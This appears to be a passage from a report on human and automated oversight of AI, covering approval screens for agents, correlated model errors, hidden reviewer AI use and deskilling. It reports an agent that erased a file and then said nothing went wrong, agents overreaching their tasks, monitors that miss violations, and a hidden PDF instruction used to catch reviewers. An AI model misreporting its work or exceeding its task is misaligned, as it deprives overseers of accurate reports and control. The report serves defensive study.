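Developers often add explanations to a tool's answers, hoping readers will spot bad reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

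Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Sources are therefore more useful than explanations to a reviewer whose main job is to catch a filter's mistakes. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

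In a summary for misuse review, the sources would be links to the messages behind each statement, which would help a reviewer catch false statements. In the pensioner case, though, the reviewer could follow every link and find every statement confirmed. No link would lead to message 41, because no statement refers to it.

Another idea is to show how the tool reached its answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

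| What the screen showed | Followed the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The fuller displays led people to follow the AI more often, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was good, although everyone would have done even better by always following it. People rejected wrong advice significantly less often when they saw the separate verdicts. They also rejected it less often with explanations, but that drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

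The separate verdicts had this effect only when they agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Conflicting verdicts did not change people's decisions. Ignoring them was not a mistake, because the AI was no more likely to be wrong when its verdicts conflicted. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would learn to use conflicts that did make an error more likely. On a review screen, a reassuring summary beside a low risk score might persuade a reviewer in the same way, even if one model had produced both.

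### Requests to approve an agent's actions

An AI agent often asks the user for permission before taking a risky step. The user then has to judge a description of the action, often written by the agent itself. If the agent has misunderstood the task or the effects of a command, its description will contain the same misunderstanding, so it can mislead the user even when the agent is not being deceptive.

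*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately afterwards stated that no problems had occurred. The paper found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave them too little information to judge it, with some reports involving both problems.

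Uninformative requests can mislead software as well as people. In 52 reports, a filter judged a command by its wording, which does not reliably indicate its effects. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine to both a filter and a user, whatever the script contains. The filter and the user can therefore miss the same harmful action even if neither influences the other.

These counts do not show how often approval fails, because people are unlikely to file a public report when they read a request, refuse it and carry on working. An AI agent also helped label the reports, although the researchers checked its output.

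When users approve everything, it is often because they receive so many requests, sometimes hundreds in a session. This tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many is called approval fatigue. An approval given out of fatigue can also affect later actions. One approval screen reproduced by Zhong and colleagues offers to stop asking about a command that edits files, so a user who accepts could be authorising later edits that they never see. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that developers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

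Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether letting users set rules in advance solves this problem. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

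One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who controlled the actions | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked |
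|---|---|---|
| Participant, one action at a time | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model, with some referred to the participant | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. The rules decided little on their own because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

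The approval rates in the last column come from an exploratory analysis and are harder to compare. Participants with rules were asked only about categories they had marked "ask", while the other groups had to decide on all seven overreaching actions. Yan's data do not show why the group with rules approved more. Some approvals may also have been sensible. About nine in ten people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not alarming. Without that action, the rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

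The second group's result matters most for layered safeguards. The model, acting as the automated layer, caught all seven overreaching actions and referred them to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Yan had worded the requests neutrally. Requests written by the agent itself might be more persuasive, but this study did not test them.

Better approval requests can reduce mistaken approvals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless until someone considers what came before. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has copied the raw invoice data into the file.

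In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
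| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. The effect of the last step, which only reorganised those facts, is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The analysis was exploratory, and each screen had only 20 users. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use, so people could more easily fall into the habit of approving.

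The fourth screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, this monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. Hossain and colleagues designed it both to block violations and to supply the statement the user reads, so if it missed the raw invoice data, it would let the action through without warning the user. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so their 24.2% miss rate does not apply to violations that the monitor misses. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing people with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements next.

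Users can sometimes review what an agent has done instead of approving its actions beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lists the files the agent actually changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent saw the changes as consistent with the task, so the user would have to notice them. The file system can't undo a password leak, so it still has to request approval before an agent reads sensitive files.

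### The strike on a school in Minab

After a disaster, investigators may be unable to tell how much a human decision depended on AI. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. The press reports and Palantir could both be right. Outdated intelligence could have misled both the software and the officers, even if the officers had not relied on the software. To tell whether over-reliance played a part, investigators would need to know what the officers saw,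 what else they checked and what they would have decided without the system. Records might show the first two, but they cannot directly show the third.

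## Review tools that share a model with the automated filter

In the running example, the tool showed the reviewer the filter's verdict, and as a result she missed 70% of the cases the filter had missed. A tool that produced a separate verdict might have corrected some of those mistakes. The number would depend partly on which model the tool ran on.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the filter runs on a language model called model A and has passed the pensioner letters. The company can support its reviewer in four ways.

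The simplest tool repeats the filter's output, perhaps reworded as "low risk". It adds no information about the case, so only the reviewer's own analysis is independent of the filter.

The company could instead ask model A again with a new prompt, such as "What is this user trying to achieve?" The new prompt or chance variation between runs might expose the fraud. But if the model learned in training to treat polite letters from banks as harmless, it will probably do so both times.

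A tool built on model B, from another developer, may have different blind spots because that model was trained differently. But model B has probably learned from much of the same public text, and it reads the same conversation.

If the reviewer uses no AI tool, she reads the conversation herself, and no model influences both the filter and her decision. The filter and the reviewer still work from the same evidence and company policy, and they face the same difficulties in the case.

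### How often the tool can be wrong

Let *a* now stand for the share of the filter's misses that the review tool also gets wrong. As before, the reviewer misses 5% of harmful cases when the tool is right and 70% when it is wrong, so:

conditional miss rate = 0.05 × (1 − *a*) + 0.70 × *a* = 0.05 + 0.65*a*

| Share of the filter's misses that the tool also gets wrong (*a*) | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate if the filter misses 10% |
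|---|---|---|
| 100% (the tool repeats the filter) | 70% | 7% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 23% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 1.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. The tool helps only below the 23% limit calculated earlier, where the joint miss rate matches the unaided reviewer's 2%. More generally, let u be the unaided reviewer's miss rate on the filter's misses, r her miss rate when the tool is right and w her miss rate when it is wrong. Then:

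break-even *a* = (u − r) / (w − r)

Reviewers who resist wrong advice can work with a tool that is wrong more often. If they missed 40% of cases when the tool was wrong, instead of 70%, the limit on the tool's error rate would rise from 23% to 43%. The limit also rises when the filter's misses are hard for people to catch. If unaided reviewers would miss half of them, the limit is 69%, assuming that reviewers with the tool accept nearly all its correct warnings, even about cases that look innocent to them. If they missed 20% of the cases the tool got right, the limit would be 60%.

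Most studies of AI models report the correlation between their errors, not *a*. If the filter and the tool each miss a share p of harmful cases, the earlier correlation formula gives:

*a* = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, *a* reaches 23% at a correlation of about 0.15 and 69% at about 0.66. These thresholds are only a rough guide to reading the measured correlations, because the studies mostly count errors of every kind on question-answering or grading tasks, whereas a filter's misses are all errors in one direction.

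### Asking the same model again

Two components that share a model can fail together almost every time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two such agents. With a 10% miss rate, that would put *a* at about 93%, so the review tool would be hardly better than one that repeated the filter's verdict. Substituting a different model significantly lowered the correlation in all six comparisons. Choosing a substitute from a different vendor brought no consistent further benefit, but the experiment included only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another.

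*When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) found a smaller difference when models reviewed the same material for errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of everything either one found, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. Changing the context and information given to the same model left the overlap at 60%, so new instructions alone may not change much. These figures measure overlap in what the models found, not in what they missed, and the overlap can also fall because one model finds more than the other.

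A second run of model A could still help if it is given more context than the filter had. A filter that scores one message at a time cannot connect the list of customers' worries with the telephone script, but the same model might if given the whole conversation.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would:

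similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also reflects the models' confidence. Expected agreement is the chance that independent models would both be right, plus the chance that they would choose the same wrong option.

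For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

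The measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. When the only possible answers are "harmful" and "harmless", two models that both miss a case always give the same wrong answer, so this kind of disagreement can't occur. For definite yes-or-no answers from two models with the same error rate, the measure equals the correlation ρ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The study used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, and it did not establish why the mistakes had become more similar.

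Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. When the filter and the review tool check another AI's work, such as an agent's commands, both may be more likely to accept its mistakes if all three run on similar models.

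*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong, so it doesn't estimate *a*. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another.

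Tools sold under different brand names may use the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A review tool from a different vendor could therefore behave almost exactly like the automated filter.

### Nine judges with about two votes

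If one extra model adds little, a company might try a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli used a formula from survey sampling to convert this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges:

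effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the panel, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the average of the nine votes is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. If the correlation stays the same, adding judges cannot raise the effective number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. A reviewer who saw nine matching verdicts could easily take them for much stronger evidence than they were.

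Using models from different families barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Rewording the prompt did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since the answer key was a majority opinion and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with fixed correct answers.

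### Newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test on more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models chose the better of two responses and were right 91% to 93% of the time. However, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the correlation formula, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. In the running example, an *a* of 60% would give a joint miss rate of 4.4%.

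On a safety dataset, the three models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. That puts *a* at about 72%, above even the 69% limit for cases that people find hard. The models' inaccuracy explains part of this, because independent models with the same error rate would have an *a* of 29%. The 72% figure could also be too high if the dataset's labels contain a consistent bias that the models do not share, since the models would then appear to make the same errors.

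Errors were much less alike when a leading model was paired with a weaker one. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters. The small models were right only 66% of the time, though, so at the models' average accuracies, a small model would still be wrong on about 43% of a leading model's errors, compared with 48% for another leading model. A review tool's errors can therefore be nearly independent of the filter's, and the tool can still miss many of the same cases because it misses so many overall.

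The cause of the high correlation is unclear. The correlation barely changed when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small models. It fell slightly when they trained three small models further on human preferences, a common step in developing chatbots.

In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems all failed the same 11 of 32 difficult patient cases, but that overlap makes the systems look more alike than they are. Most systems failed most of the cases, so they would have shared many failures by chance. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail results, compared with 66.8% if they had been independent. That is a similarity of only about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The paper nonetheless concludes that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion", and on one hip X-ray every system missed the same second fracture. A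 review tool would also face a similarly difficult set of cases, because the easy ones rarely get past the filter.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks, points the other way. The two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 among themselves. These correlations compare the size of the deviations, not whether two models miss the same case. They also conflict with Kohli's results, in which a Claude and a Gemini model were the most similar pair, at 0.60. Similarity evidently varies with the task, so a company cannot safely use a value of *a* from someone else's benchmark.

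### How independent people are

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on each item carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours people, because their labels were scored against their own majority view. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, compared with 0.77 among the three AI models described earlier.

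These figures compare people with other people, so they don't show how an unaided reviewer's errors correlate with the filter's. Her value as a backup depends on that correlation. Removing the AI tool may not bring it to zero, since people and models can share biases, as the forecasting data suggested.

### Grading what the layers share

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an AI system report how much technology the auditor shares with that system, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also assume a beta factor for each grade. With a miss rate of 10%, these beta factors imply the following values of *a* for a review tool.

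| Grade | What the tool shares with the filter | Implied *a* | Joint miss rate in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, software and hosting | 90% | 6.4% |
| 1 | Software, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | 71% | 5.1% |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | 49% | 3.7% |
| 3 | No trained component, and the tool gets its data by a separate route | 14% | 1.4% |

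Only grade 3 lowers the joint miss rate below the unaided reviewer's 2%. If the filter's misses are also hard for people, and the unaided rate is therefore 5%, grade 2 also helps and grade 1 makes almost no difference. Ghanem and Al-Bander based the grade 2 value on Kohli's panel and assumed the others, so the order of the grades is more reliable than the percentages.

Under their rule for missing information, a tool cannot be graded above 1 if its vendor does not disclose which model it uses, because "unknown is not independent". This would affect many commercial tools.

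The paper's scheme treats a human who repeats a check as sharing no components with the system being checked, so it lists the auditor's technology only if the auditor is an AI agent. Read literally, it would give full credit for independence to a reviewer who works from a summary written by the filter's own model. The paper's treatment of simple rule-based checkers suggests a better approach. These checkers contain no AI, but one that reads records through the same software connection as the system it checks inherits any faults in that connection. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary of a case likewise inherits the summary's omissions, so the inventory should include her tools.

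However, giving the reviewer the same grade as her tool would be too harsh, because she sometimes rejects its advice. On these figures, a grade 0 tool working alone would catch 10% of the filter's misses, while a reviewer using it would catch 36%. An assessor therefore needs to know both the tool's grade and how often the reviewer overrides it when it is wrong.

### A second model and an outside standard

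Another developer's model may be useful for review because it may have knowledge that the first one lacks. Zietsman (2026) gives an example from software, where companies increasingly use AI to review code that AI has written. In a small experiment, four AI reviewers each examined five short programs five times. Each program contained one planted bug that broke a specialist rule, and the reviewers were not given the rules. In one program, the bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it in every run and asserted that the swapped values were correct. Two other reviewers also missed it every time, while Google's Gemini caught it in all five runs.

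But diversity did not help reviewers catch a bug involving a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it in all 20 runs. Zietsman argues that using a different model makes shared errors less likely, but that reviewers also need an outside standard. Without one, they can check whether the code looks sensible but not whether it does what its users need.

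Automated tests based on correct behaviour specified in advance caught all five bugs. The comparison was unfair because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. The experiment was also very small, and two of the four reviewers used models from the same developer. Still, it shows that models from different companies can all lack the same information, in which case adding more models would not help.

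For the pensioner letters, an outside standard could be a specific rule, such as "flag any script that discourages customers from ringing the number on their bank card". With that rule, a model or a new reviewer could recognise message 41 without having learned why such a script is suspicious. Someone still has to interpret a rule about fraud, whereas a program either passes a software test or fails it. Whoever writes the rule also has to anticipate the trick, and if the filter and the reviewer both rely on a rule that omits it, they may both miss it.

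Different models with a good standard can still fail together if they receive the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses systems in which several reviewers must approve an action. It counts the fewest faults that could affect enough reviewers to get a bad action approved. When two reviewers must both approve, that number is two if they use separate sources, but one if both sources draw on the same database. Adding reviewers cannot raise the number unless the system also requires more approvals. This is a theoretical result about exposure to a fault, and a careful reviewer might still notice that something is wrong.

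In the pensioner case, the conversation log could be the shared source. If a fault cut it off after 40 messages, the filter, a review tool built on any model and a reviewer working without AI would all lack message 41. A complaint from a pensioner who had received the call would not depend on that log.

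## Undisclosed AI use and the loss of unaided skill

A company can list only the tools it knows its reviewers use. If a reviewer pastes the pensioner letters into a chatbot on her own phone, the company's records will still list her as working without AI. The records also won't show whether she could still spot the fraud unaided after a year of relying on the company's review tool. The company may therefore describe its process as including an independent human check that no longer exists.

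### AI use that reviewers keep to themselves

Some of the earliest evidence concerns crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a summarising task. They used keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which 34% of participants on another platform, Prolific, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

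Both figures are for writing tasks, which are easy to hand to a model. Workers who pick labels from a list would save less typing, so fewer of them may use AI. No published estimate seems to exist for the experts whom AI companies pay to grade models' answers.

The closest evidence on experts comes from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's launch. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used a commercial detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and classified 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use, but Emi's count doesn't separate disclosed from undisclosed use.

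The 21% may also be too high. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that the same company's detector labelled 3.1% of human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. At that rate, polishing could explain at most about 2,300 of the 15,899 reviews. But the error rate rose when the prompt included the paper or did not tell the model to preserve the content. The count probably also includes reviews in which a person chose the main points and a model expanded them.

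For a safeguard, who reached the verdict matters more than who worded the review. A reviewer who reaches her own verdict and has AI correct the grammar is as independent as she would be without AI. Emi suspects that many ICLR reviewers let AI decide the verdict too, because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores. This evidence is suggestive, but lenient reviewers might be more likely to use AI.

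*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference ICML caught reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to use it at all. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. A person checked every match. The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews containing the phrases.

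That was about 1% of all reviews, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had promised not to use it must be higher. The trick also works only on reviewers who give the PDF to a model and copy the model's text, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

### How hidden use distorts human evidence

Let c be the share of cases in which a reviewer secretly copies a model's verdict, and let *a* again be the share of the filter's misses that this model also gets wrong. If h is the reviewer's unaided miss rate on those cases, then:

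conditional miss rate = c × *a* + (1 − c) × h

For illustration, suppose c is 34%, the Prolific figure, and h is 20%. If the hidden model makes the same mistakes as the filter, the conditional miss rate is 47%. If it gets 60% of the filter's misses wrong, the rate is 34%. Hidden use would help if the model got fewer than 20% of them wrong, but the company can't check a model it doesn't know about.

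Undisclosed AI use can also distort the tests that would reveal a problem. Suppose a company uses raters' labels on 1,000 harmful cases to measure its filter, which misses 100 of them. Raters working alone recognise 80% of the harmful cases, including 80 of the 100 that the filter missed. The company calculates the correct miss rate of 80 out of 800, or 10%. If 34% of the labels instead come from a model that repeats the filter's verdicts, the raters' labels identify about 834 harmful cases, but only 53 of those that the filter missed. The measured miss rate falls to 6.3%, although the filter hasn't changed. Openly displayed suggestions can distort labels in the same way, but the company at least knows that the raters saw them.

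A human baseline, which is people's score on a test also given to a model, has the same weakness. If the model scores 90% and unaided people score 60%, the model leads by 30 points. If a third of the people copy the model's answers, the human score rises to 70% and the lead appears to be only 20 points. A developer trying to show that its model was not far ahead of people would be falsely reassured.

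Hidden AI use can also make several opinions less valuable than they look. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three reviews with a correlation of 0.49 are worth about one and a half independent ones, so an editor who believed that three people had written them would be overconfident.

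Among the actual ICLR reviews, human scores also predicted the final decision better than AI scores did. This is weaker evidence that the human reviews were better, because the decision-makers may have recognised AI-written reviews and given them less weight.

### Scoring what a worker adds to a model

Text detectors are no use for multiple-choice labels. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead measure how much a worker's answers have in common with other workers' answers beyond what a model's answers would predict. The method doesn't need an answer key:

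1. Ask a language model the same questions, and group the questions by its answer.
2. Within each group, measure how often a worker agrees with a colleague when both answer the same question.
3. Subtract how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question in that group.
4. Average the results over colleagues and groups, giving more weight to the model's more common answers.

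Suppose the model calls 100 conversations harmless, but 20 of them are harmful. Careful workers recognise 80% of those 20 and raise no false alarms. Two careful workers give the same answer 93.6% of the time when they judge the same conversation and 73.1% of the time when they judge different ones. Each worker's score is the difference, about 0.2. A worker who copies the model always answers "harmless", so she matches a careful colleague 84% of the time in both cases and scores 0.

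When there are more than two possible answers, the method first estimates from the data which pairs of answers tend to occur together, and counts those pairs as agreement. It also assumes that the workers are similar to one another and that human judgment is still the standard to aim for.

How well the score works depends on how people cheat. Some workers copy the model or answer at random, without considering the question. The score can catch them only if careful workers' answers have more in common with one another than copied answers have with each other or with careful ones, after accounting for the answers the requester got from a model. In tests with five models, this condition generally held if the requester used the same model as the cheater.

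A worker who forms her own view and then mixes it with the model's is harder to catch. In such cases, the method's guarantee holds only if the answers the requester gets from a model account for nearly everything that copied answers share with the truth and with one another. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition usually failed, even for separate runs of the same model.

They then replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. In data where people compared pairs of AI answers, a genuine worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% when the score ignored the model's answers. For labels of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, including the model's answers in the score improved this rate by only one or two percentage points. Some of the supposedly genuine workers may also have cheated, which would make the method look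 worse than it is.

A company could apply the same idea to its reviewers by grouping cases by the filter's verdict. A low score would be worth investigating even for a reviewer who had never used AI, because it would mean her decisions added little to the filter's. But harmful cases are so rare among those the filter passes that even careful reviewers would score close to zero on ordinary work, so the company would need a set of cases with many more harmful ones. Even then, the company could fail to identify a reviewer who becomes suspicious of the pensioner letters, asks a chatbot and drops her suspicion because of its answer.

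### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

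| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Someone who looked only at the later period would credit the AI with a gain of about 3 points, although doctors using it did no better than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

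The study does not establish that the doctors lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for this to be certain.

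Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. These results are also compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

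*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result and the Polish one can be reconciled if the loss is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, since AI remained in use there too, but three years of practice could have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide a loss. So far, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, but a temporary drop in performance is plausible. A temporary drop would still matter in an outage, when people would have to work unaided while still used to having the tool.

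### When the AI stops working

If the company's filter and review tool run on the same model and the provider goes offline, the filter stops nothing and the joint miss rate equals the reviewers' unaided miss rate. That rate is 20% for reviewers who have kept in practice, but 37% for those whose detection rate has fallen by about a fifth, as it did in Poland. A risk estimate that combined the chance of an outage with the reviewers' original miss rate would therefore be too low. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Catherine Menon warned that a cyber-attack could also make medical AI suddenly unavailable. An attacker who can take the model offline could choose when to exploit both the missing filter and the reviewers' loss of skill.

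These figures assume that reviewers can read everything. If they have time for only a tenth of the conversations and choose them at random, they miss 92% of the harmful ones with their skills intact and 94% if they have lost their unaided skill. The backlog then matters far more than the lost skill. Scheduled practice without AI could preserve the skill, but it would not give reviewers time to read the rest of the conversations. The company could avoid most of the danger by pausing the chatbot until the filter was working again, if it accepted the lost business.

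A planned withdrawal raises a similar problem. If the company discovers that its model has a serious blind spot, it may want to switch off both the filter and the review tool. But if the reviewers can't cope without them, it may have to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

### More work than people can read

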